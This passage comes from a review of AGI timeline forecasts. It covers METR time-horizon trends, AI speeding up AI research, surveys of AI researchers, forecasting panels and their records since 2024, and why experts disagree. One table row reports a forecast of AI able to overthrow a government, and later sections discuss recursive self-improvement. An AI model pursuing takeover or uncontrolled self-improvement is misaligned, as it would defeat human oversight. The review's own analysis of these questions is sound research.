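The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has built a fuller model from curves like this. Its main milestone is the "automated coder", which an AI company reaches when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group treats AGI as a later milestone, reached when AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

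The model first appeared around the start of 2026. Three months later, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier.

Some of the change came from new measurements and some from judgement. Kokotajlo shortened the assumed doubling time of the horizon from 5.5 months to four, which saves 15 months over ten doublings in a simple exponential calculation. Kokotajlo also judged, because Opus 4.6 was so impressive, that an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of one year rather than three, which saves about six months in the same calculation.

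A further update, in mid-2026, moved the dates only slightly earlier but changed how the model reaches them. The AI Futures Project no longer relies on time horizons alone, because nobody knows which horizon would be enough for an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. It now gives most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at the time, a doubling time of five months, and a requirement of 20. The wait is then

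5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) = 21 months,

which points to spring 2028.

Current uplift is hard to measure. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees estimated theirs at about 4, which would shorten the wait to 13 months. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the bottom of the range from a METR study, as roughly a lower bound, and that value would lengthen the wait to 44 months. People may overestimate how much a tool helps them. METR, however, thought its own figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part.

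The model's third method extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company, but revenue can also be misleading. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so growth in the total would speed up as Anthropic became a larger part of it, even if neither company grew any faster.

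All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because the same people chose the parameters for each method. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views.

The forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out the chance that regulation or a deliberate pause slows it down. The AI Futures Project's dates should move later for anyone who thinks such delays are likely.

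### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Time horizons mainly cover software tasks. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch estimates a capability score for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark by finding the values that best fit the results. Because the benchmarks overlap, Epoch can compare an old model with a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

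The best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In November 2026 Epoch reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached a record 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the trend. Another year at 14 points would take the record to 188. But no score on the index corresponds to AGI, so extending the trend doesn't give a date for AGI. The two models at the top of the index were among those that fell short in Hong's tests of real work.

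Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI has a unit that always represents the same amount of improvement. A five-point rise in a score might be a small improvement at one place on the scale and a huge one at another. Readiness levels also lack such a unit. Lewis's objection applies less to time horizons, because an hour of human work has a meaning outside the test. Even so, going from one hour to two may be easier or harder than going from one month to two.

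### Is AI speeding up AI research?

If AI helps researchers build better AI, extrapolating from the past rate of progress will underestimate the future rate. METR investigated this at Anthropic from August to October 2026, using internal benchmark results, records of computing and staff, and about 15 interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

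Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

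METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast, it would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training computing did not explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year.

Outsiders can check only part of the evidence for this acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. It adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published figures support some acceleration, but readers have to trust METR's judgement that it is close to a doubling.

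METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small pilot that supports the same conclusion. People had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. That is a large gain between two generations of AI, but it comes from one task whose result is easy to measure.

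If time horizons also grew twice as fast, doubling every two months instead of four, the 80% horizon would reach a working month in April 2027 instead of April 2028. If the acceleration continued to build, the date would be earlier still. At double speed, a year's worth of progress at the old pace takes six months. If each such year's worth doubles the speed again, the next takes three months, the one after that takes six weeks, and an unlimited amount of progress fits into 12 months. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly says that naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra now works at METR but did not work on the assessment.

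Unlimited progress in a year is impossible, so the compounding must weaken at some point. Experiments need computing power and time, and faster programming doesn't remove either limit. There is also little sign yet that AI can do all of a researcher's job. METR (2026) considered Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step forward on tasks with checkable results, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

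### What has to hold for the curve to continue

Extrapolating a trend assumes that whatever drove it will keep growing. The computing used to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year, while chips have provided only about 35% more computing per dollar. To sustain that trend, spending on the largest training runs has to roughly triple every year. At that rate, a $1 billion training run becomes an $80 billion one after four years, which the biggest technology companies might be able to afford, and a $6.5 trillion one after eight, which they could not. Better algorithms could make up for some of the shortfall, especially if AI helps to find them. Otherwise, a forecast that extends today's curve past the early 2030s assumes growth in spending that is unlikely to last.

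Extrapolation also assumes that the measured tasks represent what AGI must do. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software, though they were growing at similar rates. Computer use would need five to seven doublings to reach the current software horizon, or about two years at four months each. Self-driving horizons doubled only about every 20 months. If AGI has to do everything, its date depends on the last necessary ability to arrive, so the fastest curve is the least useful for estimating it.

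The last requirement is that nothing essential is missing. The official air speed record rose from 41 km/h in 1906 to about 3,530 km/h in 1976, doubling roughly every 11 years. A forecaster who extended that curve would have expected about 85,000 km/h by 2026, twice the speed needed to leave the Earth. The 1976 record for a jet aircraft still stands, because going faster required different engines and materials, which few customers wanted to pay for. METR notes that the early part of a curve that will eventually flatten looks almost the same as exponential growth, so its own measurements so far can't show where a ceiling might be.

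A readiness assessment is better suited to finding a missing component. METR's tasks are self-contained, so an agent can do well on them without remembering anything from one task to the next. If a job requires lasting memory, an assessor has to list memory as a critical technology and find evidence for its readiness level, however long the software horizon is. But that level doesn't measure how quickly memory is improving. Suppose the 80% software horizon reaches a working month in April 2028, and lasting memory isn't ready until 2033. An AI worker that needs both can't arrive before 2033. A forecaster could get the 2028 date from the curve and identify memory as the remaining obstacle from the assessment, but would need separate evidence to estimate the 2033 date.

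## What surveys and forecasting panels say, and how they have scored

When no measured trend covers an ability that AGI needs, such as lasting memory, forecasters have to rely on judgement. Surveys and forecasting panels collect these judgements from hundreds or thousands of people. The year by which they give AGI a 50% chance of arriving ranges from about 2030 to 2116, and much of that range comes from differences in definitions and wording. Since 2024 most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI would improve on tests. That is a reason to favour the earlier dates somewhat more, but it is weaker evidence about AGI than it looks.

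### The largest survey of AI researchers

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. Participants were randomly assigned a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which 1,714 answered, or one about full automation of labour, which 774 answered. Their combined forecasts gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. For full automation of labour, the corresponding years were 2037 and 2116.

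| Survey round | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT came out. The larger sample doesn't explain the jump, because respondents from the four new venues answered much like those from the original two. Forecasts for specific tasks changed far less. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, such as folding laundry, the date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of success moved one year earlier on average.

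AI Impacts, which runs the survey, defends the sample in its *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with strong views on the dangers of AI, and respondents were paid. The 15% response rate still leaves room for bias. People who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to reply and expected HLMI sooner, so a complete response would probably have given a slightly earlier date. The respondents are experts in AI but not necessarily in forecasting, and AI Impacts itself recommends treating their forecasts as rough estimates.

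### How wording moves the date

Respondents given probabilities and asked for years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040. Those given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The versions were assigned at random, so the question format probably caused most of this 17-year difference. Perhaps a list of dates stretching decades ahead makes a long wait seem normal.

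Asking about occupations instead of tasks had a much larger effect, even though the two milestones should fall close together. Grace and colleagues don't know why, but the questions also differed in other ways. Before estimating when full automation would arrive, respondents had to estimate when surgeons and three other occupations would be automated, and to think of a job that would be among the last automated. This may have made the jobs that are hardest to automate more salient. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

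Quoting either date alone therefore leaves out the answers to the other question. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, combined the answers to both questions and got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The middle half of respondents put the chance by 2048 anywhere from 1% to 60%.

Part of the change came from using the median respondent at each date instead of the average. Suppose five people give probabilities of 0%, 0%, 5%, 60% and 90% for some year. Their average is 31%, but their median is 5%. The two methods differ most when opinion is polarised, as it was on full automation by 2100, where many respondents were close to 0% and many others close to 100%. Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is the better choice, and only moderate confidence in combining the questions. The gap between 2047 and 2073 therefore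 shows that an analyst's reasonable choices can move the headline date by 26 years using the same survey answers, and the later date isn't a correction of the earlier one.

### A survey about method, not dates

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey was published in March 2025 as part of the *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research* (AAAI, 2025). It had 475 respondents, 67% of them academics and 19% from companies, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*.

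That wording doesn't ask when AGI will arrive, or whether another method might produce it. Suppose two respondents both think scaling has a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2036. If it doesn't, one of them thinks a new method has a 60% chance of doing so by then, and the other thinks 5%. Their forecasts for 2036 are

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 68% and 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 24%.

Both would answer "unlikely". The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* adds that over 60% of respondents saw a role in human-like reasoning for symbolic methods, which work with explicit rules and logic. That is also a view about method. The phrase "current approaches" is vague too. Training on problems with checkable answers was only just becoming common, and respondents might have disagreed about whether it counted as scaling or as a new idea.

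### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Most surveys ask different people each time, so a change in the average may reflect a change in who answered. The Forecasting Research Institute instead puts new questions to a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The panel's eighth round of questions ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. For the year this would happen, if it does, the median expert gave a median of 2050 and the median superforecaster gave 2047.

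Because 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%, the experts' overall probability reaches even odds when the figure that assumes AGI by 2100 is 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% the experts gave for 2050 and the 75% they gave for 2065. On a straight line between those points, the date is

2050 + ½ × 15 = 2057.5,

or the middle of 2057. If the superforecasters' answers were equally spread out, their date would be about 2054.

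Experts also seem to expect very large effects before AGI. The panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's ten-level scale, on which electricity is level 8, agriculture level 9 and the rise of humans level 10. On average, experts gave a combined 35% chance to levels 9 and 10, but their answers on AGI imply only about a 22% chance of it by 2040. The gap may come partly from comparing averages with medians. It may also mean that some experts think AI could matter as much as farming did without doing every desk job well.

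The Forecasting Research Institute describes its AGI test in two ways. The main definition in its summary requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote refers to "top human performance". A panellist using the footnote's standard would reasonably give a later date.

The panel's first wave, which drew stronger criticism, described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030. It asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of that year, choose each as the best match for what had happened. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the Institute at first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal explained that a share of votes is not a probability. Someone certain that a quarter of the panel would vote "rapid" whatever happened would answer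 25%, even if they thought that scenario had almost no chance of winning the vote. The Institute corrected its wording. The AGI question in the eighth wave asks for a probability instead.

Critics also thought that the slow scenario was too fast. It included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some modern homes by the end of 2030, while forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did not expect a capable household robot until mid-2032. One of the panel's researchers replied that respondents were choosing the closest match, so anyone expecting slower progress could still choose "slow". That is a fair defence of the totals, but describing so much progress as "slow" may have encouraged respondents to see rapid progress as normal.

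A median also doesn't show how much the panellists disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### Metaculus and the 2022 tournament

Metaculus lets anyone forecast and scores the forecasts. Its two main AGI questions are settled by tests instead of expert agreement. For "weak" AGI, a single system has to pass a Turing test by seeming human in conversation, resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on the mathematics section of a US college admission exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. "Strong" AGI requires passing a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to identify the machine, scoring high on exam and programming questions, and controlling a robot that can assemble a complicated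 model car. Neither question requires the system to hold a job or be cheap, so a system could meet both sets of criteria while falling well short of HLMI.

On 31 October 2022, Metaculus forecasters gave even odds of weak AGI by 2028 and strong AGI by 2040. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts for questions with similar resolution rules once put AGI about 50 years away but now put it around 2030, even where the rules require robotics.

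The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ended the same day in 2022, produced much later dates. Hadshar, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting in teams, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts. The questions included when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists, and when there would be an "advanced AI" that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and learn *Montezuma's Revenge*.

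| Group | Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date for advanced AI (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 (2035–2120) |
| Experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 (2029–2097) |

Only about 30 superforecasters and 12 to 24 experts answered these questions, so a few more experts could change the expert figures a lot.

The definition mattered here too. A follow-up survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or that transformed the world to a comparable degree. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070. Despite the extra 20 years, that was lower than the chance they had given of Bostrom agreeing by 2050 that AGI existed. The comparison isn't exact, because more people answered the follow-up.

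Superforecasters have since moved much closer to the experts. On the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2026, their answers implied a more than 40% chance of AGI by 2050, about twice the tournament's figure, although the definitions differ.

Sarma and colleagues argue that the case for earlier dates is stronger because forecasts from surveys, prediction sites and computing models have all moved earlier. But these methods are not fully independent. One tournament team justified its forecast by citing Metaculus, the AI Impacts survey and Cotra's estimates. If forecasters rely on each other's forecasts, a shift in one can spread to the others without any new evidence about AI.

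### Always twenty years away

Old forecasts of AGI have a poor record. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions, going back to 1950, of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts gave dates similar to those of non-experts and to those in predictions that had already failed. If people answer "in about twenty years" whatever the state of the technology, we can learn almost nothing about the technology from their answer.

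The surveys of AI researchers have not followed that pattern. The predicted wait for HLMI was 45 years in the 2016 survey, 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. If respondents had been repeating a habitual number, the wait would have stayed the same and the predicted date would have moved later each time. They were reacting to something, though it could have been the publicity around ChatGPT as well as its capabilities. The 24-year wait also falls within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found to be common.

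### Forecasts tested since 2024

Shorter-range forecasts are easier to score, and most of the recent ones have underestimated how fast AI would progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached that standard in July 2025. This result alone doesn't prove the forecasts were bad, because events with low forecast probabilities should sometimes happen.

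The misses since then have mostly been in the same direction. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts from the previous 18 months, including some he made as a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
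| Share of work tasks using AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's, so typical forecasters missed by even more. In his ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as developments they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. Todd had argued in March 2025 that AGI could well arrive by 2030, so he has some interest in this conclusion. But he also reports that his revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 may prove too high.

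He gives two reasons for his mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he guessed that it would settle between the old trend and the new one, but it stayed on the faster one. He also misjudged how test scores rise. When scores are low, a small gain such as 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

The panel's forecast for METR's time horizon shows the first mistake clearly. When the eighth wave began, the longest task that any model completed with 80% success took people 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster 3.5. Doubling every seven months, METR's original long-run trend, would give

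1.5 × 2^(8.4/7) = 3.4 hours.

The more recent pace of four months would give 6.4 hours, and Todd had forecast six. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which nearly reached the median forecast for the whole year with more than seven months to go.

The same experts' median forecast for reaching a horizon of eight hours at 80% success was 2030. If the horizon reached 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and kept doubling every seven months, it would reach eight hours in September 2027. The superforecasters' median of 2028 is much closer to that date. The experts may have expected progress to slow sharply, or they may not have compared their two answers.

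Mathematics produced the largest error. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of over 1,000 researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. Alpöge and Claude proved one of those problems, the Riemann hypothesis, 28 years ahead of that forecast. Whether a proof guided by a mathematician should count depends on how much independence the question required. The proof clearly satisfies the panel's question, which also covered substantial assistance from AI. Experts gave that a 60% chance by 2040, according to Murphy and colleagues. Todd had given a Millennium solution only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

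Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast in one survey was mostly accurate for tests related to AI research. Half of the survey's respondents expected HLMI by 2030, far earlier than the researchers in the larger surveys. But *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that respondents who answered before OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 gave a median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 that o3 had already beaten. Those who answered afterwards gave higher forecasts.

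Forecasters who follow AI closely also change their minds quickly. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029, meaning a system good enough that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human ones without AI. After METR's assessment of Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now thought such a system would probably arrive during 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed progress. Their group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, has a good record so far. Todd reports that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as it described. The 2027 forecast still depends heavily on METR's assessment, and the best evidence in that assessment is mostly secret.

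### From test scores to AGI dates

A forecaster who has underestimated progress on every test should at least consider whether the same bias makes their AGI date too late. But the misses in Todd's table are not independent evidence. Better models raise test scores, attract customers and bring in revenue, so one mistaken assumption about the trend would produce all the misses.

How far a forecast should move after fast progress on tests depends on what else could explain that progress. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 20% probability that AI improves quickly on tests and AGI comes by 2035, 30% that AI improves quickly on tests but AGI comes later, and 50% that AI improves slowly on tests and AGI comes later. If the forecaster thinks the recent scores were five times as likely under either of the first two possibilities as under the third, the relative weights become 20, 30 and 50/5 = 10.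 Dividing each by their total of 60 gives new probabilities of 33%, 50% and 17%.

The chance of AGI by 2035 rises substantially, from 20% to 33%. But fast progress on tests with AGI arriving only after 2035 is still one and a half times as likely as AGI by 2035, because the scores were equally likely in both cases. If AGI needs an ability that the tests don't measure, even a perfect record of forecasting test scores wouldn't show when that ability will arrive.

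Economic forecasts haven't shown whose AGI timelines are right either. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, but many people who expect AGI in the early 2030s would have expected the same. Forecasts of when AI will take over entire jobs, or keep learning through a year of work, would better distinguish people who expect AGI by then from those who don't. Sarma and colleagues note that the field still lacks resolved forecasts for checking anyone's AGI dates.

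## Why experts who see the same evidence disagree

Experts can study the same results and still give dates for AGI that are decades apart, because no AGI forecasts have resolved to show who is right. Part of the gap arises because forecasters date different events or use the same term in different ways. The rest comes from disagreement about AI itself. The sharpest dispute in late 2026 is over how fast AI will improve once it does AI research.

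### Who is predicting what

Several well-known people gave forecasts in the autumn of 2026. Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil gave theirs in Patel's discussion *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), and Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI, gave his in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) and The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) report the views of two founders of DeepMind. Sarma and colleagues quote an earlier forecast by Dario Amodei. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan give theirs in their essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026).

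| Forecaster | Position | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | On OpenAI's board, but speaking privately | AI able to overthrow the government, if nobody slows development | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Shane Legg | Co-founder of DeepMind | "Minimal AGI" | Provisionally 65% before 2028 |
| Dario Amodei | Head of Anthropic | AI at Nobel laureate level in several fields | One to two years from January 2026 |
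| Demis Hassabis | Co-founder of DeepMind | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI Futures Project; formerly at OpenAI | AI better than any human expert | Above 50% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | Researcher at Google DeepMind | AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil | As above | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
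| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan | Researchers; Narayanan is at Princeton | AI's effects on society | No date; people and organisations set the pace |

One person could believe all three forecasts from Legg, Hassabis and Erdil, because they are about different milestones. For example, minimal AGI might arrive in 2027, a system with every human cognitive ability in 2029, and full automation around 2040. Hassabis's standard is especially high. One test he has proposed is whether an AI that knew only the science of 1911 could work out general relativity. Kokotajlo and Erdil, however, gave different odds for the same event, so different definitions can't explain their disagreement.

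Almost everyone in the table has something to gain from their forecast. Leaders of AI companies can raise money more easily if investors think AGI is close. Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024) describes Kokotajlo as a former OpenAI forecaster. He now works at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that takes donations, and alarming forecasts probably attract some of those donations. Narayanan co-wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, so a sudden leap in AI would be awkward for him.

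These interests explain less of the disagreement than one might expect. Erdil works for a developer and helped start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, yet he expects slower progress than Kokotajlo, who left the industry. In 2011, when DeepMind was a small start-up with nothing to sell, Legg wrote in a blog post that his mean estimate for the arrival of human-level AI was 2028.

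Company leaders' track record is a better basis for correcting their forecasts. Todd found that the developments they predicted for the near term took up to three times as long as they expected. If the same held over longer periods, which nobody has tested, Hassabis's forecast of two to three years would become two to nine.

### Disputes about words

Some forecasts are too vague to disagree with. The *State of AI Report 2026*, from the AI investor Nathan Benaich, ends its predictions with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report doesn't define AGI, so nobody can score the prediction fairly. Benaich does score his predictions, and he counted two of the previous year's ten as correct, five as partly correct and three as wrong.

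The title of a scenario can also look like a forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in *AI 2027* that the title shows roughly their mode, the single most likely date, while the authors' medians for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035. For example, if someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 15% in 2029, and spreads the other 50% thinly over later years, their mode is 2027 but their median is the end of 2029.

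"Takeoff", the period of rapid improvement after AI reaches human level, causes even more confusion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond people in almost every field. In his terms, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Christiano's definition uses the economy instead. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles over one. Doubling in four years requires annual growth of

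2^(1/4) − 1 = 19%,

compared with about 3% for the world economy today. Someone who expects a "slow takeoff" in Christiano's sense therefore expects the fastest growth in history.

Forecasts also differ in what they assume about politics. Christiano's one-in-three estimate and the AI Futures Project's dates both apply only if nobody slows AI development.

### Three questions about the world

Differing definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, working in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They cite a question from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 panel about whether AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter at 30% or less. They were all answering the same question, so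 most of the gap probably came from different views of AI. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, and this favoured the higher forecasts.

Sarma and colleagues trace disagreement about AGI to three questions. One is whether current methods are enough. People who think so point out that scaling laws have held as models grew by several orders of magnitude, and see no reason for them to stop holding. Doubters reply that models still fail on unfamiliar problems, and that developers will run out of good, public, human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Some doubters also argue that current systems can't invent the methods that would replace them. Both sides expect scores on existing tests to keep rising, so Sarma and colleagues propose checking instead whether models that cost $10 billion or more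 to train can handle truly new problems.

Experts also disagree about how quickly capable AI would spread through the economy. In one experiment, consultants at Boston Consulting Group who used GPT-4 did more and better work on tasks within its abilities, but substantially worse work on tasks outside them. METR found that experienced programmers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Research in Denmark found that AI had almost no effect on the labour market up to early 2024.

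These results are old by the standards of AI, and newer ones might not settle the disagreement either. Both sides would predict weak early figures, since electricity also had little measurable effect on productivity at first. People who expect rapid change also argue that much better AI could solve its own deployment problems, which no study of current tools can test.

Finally, experts disagree about how fast AI will improve once it does AI research itself. Progress might speed up gradually, with each improvement visible before the next, or years of progress might happen in months inside a laboratory. Shortages of chips, data or ideas could also leave a decade or more between automated research and superintelligence.

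The review combines the answers into four positions:

| Position | Are current methods enough? | Spread through the economy | Progress once AI does research | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling maximalist | Yes, with small improvements | Probably fast | Fast | AGI in the late 2020s to early 2030s |
| Paradigm-shift advocate, nearer end | No, but targeted changes in design would be | Uncertain | Gradual | AGI in the mid-2030s to 2040s |
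| Paradigm-shift advocate, sceptical end | No, AGI needs a new approach | Not stated | Too early to ask | AGI in the 2050s or later |
| Economic sceptic | Possibly | Slow | Possibly fast, but only in laboratories | Economic transformation in the 2040s or later |

The table is a useful summary, but each row combines opinions that people can hold separately. Byrnes, for example, thinks AGI needs a new learning algorithm and expects extremely fast progress afterwards, a combination that doesn't fit any row. The economic sceptic's date also refers to a different event from the dates in the other rows.

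Language models drafted most of the review. The human authors directed and revised the text, and found wrong dates, misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist. Each author then checked every reference, but the figures are still worth comparing with the originals. For instance, the review states that the survey milestone of full automation of labour requires economic deployment, but Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. The mistake makes the milestone's late date look like a forecast about the economy rather than about capability.

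### What divides Kokotajlo and Erdil

Patel expected a debate but found that Kokotajlo and Erdil agreed on a lot. Both think the situation is serious enough that the world needs a proper plan. Their odds are also closer than they may seem. Erdil gives an explosion in AI ability a 20% chance, or odds of one to four, so evidence four times as likely in a world heading for one as in a world that isn't would bring Erdil to 50%.

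Erdil says their main disagreement is about the "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI finds more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of chips and a roughly fixed amount of real-world data, which produces better AI, which finds further improvements. The loop continues long enough to fit perhaps ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years because he thinks the evidence for it is too weak.

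Kokotajlo reaches his higher figure in two steps. He thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI will take over the whole AI research process in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029, and that progress will probably accelerate a lot after that. Suppose he gives automated research an 80% chance of arriving early enough, and a 65% chance of then producing AI better than any human expert before 2029. Multiplying the two gives 52%. Someone who accepted the 80% but lowered the second probability to 25% would get 20%, which is Erdil's figure. These inputs are invented, but they show that two people can agree about when AI will automate research and still disagree about what follows.

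Kokotajlo's forecast also doesn't require current methods to be enough for AGI, only good enough to automate the search for better ones. He expects weaknesses such as poor data efficiency to disappear fairly quickly once AI does the research. The host takes a similar view in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). He expects superintelligence by 2030, although he has argued for a year and a half that missing learning abilities make today's models less productive. A list of AI's current weaknesses therefore won't persuade someone who expects AI to fix them soon that AGI is far off.

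Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose the efficiency of AI software is proportional to *R*^*r*, where *R* is the total research effort so far. If AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency also doubles the effort that goes in each month. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, take 20 months when *r* is 2 and five years when *r* is 1. When *r* is ½ they take about 500 years. A fairly small disagreement about *r* can therefore produce completely different forecasts.

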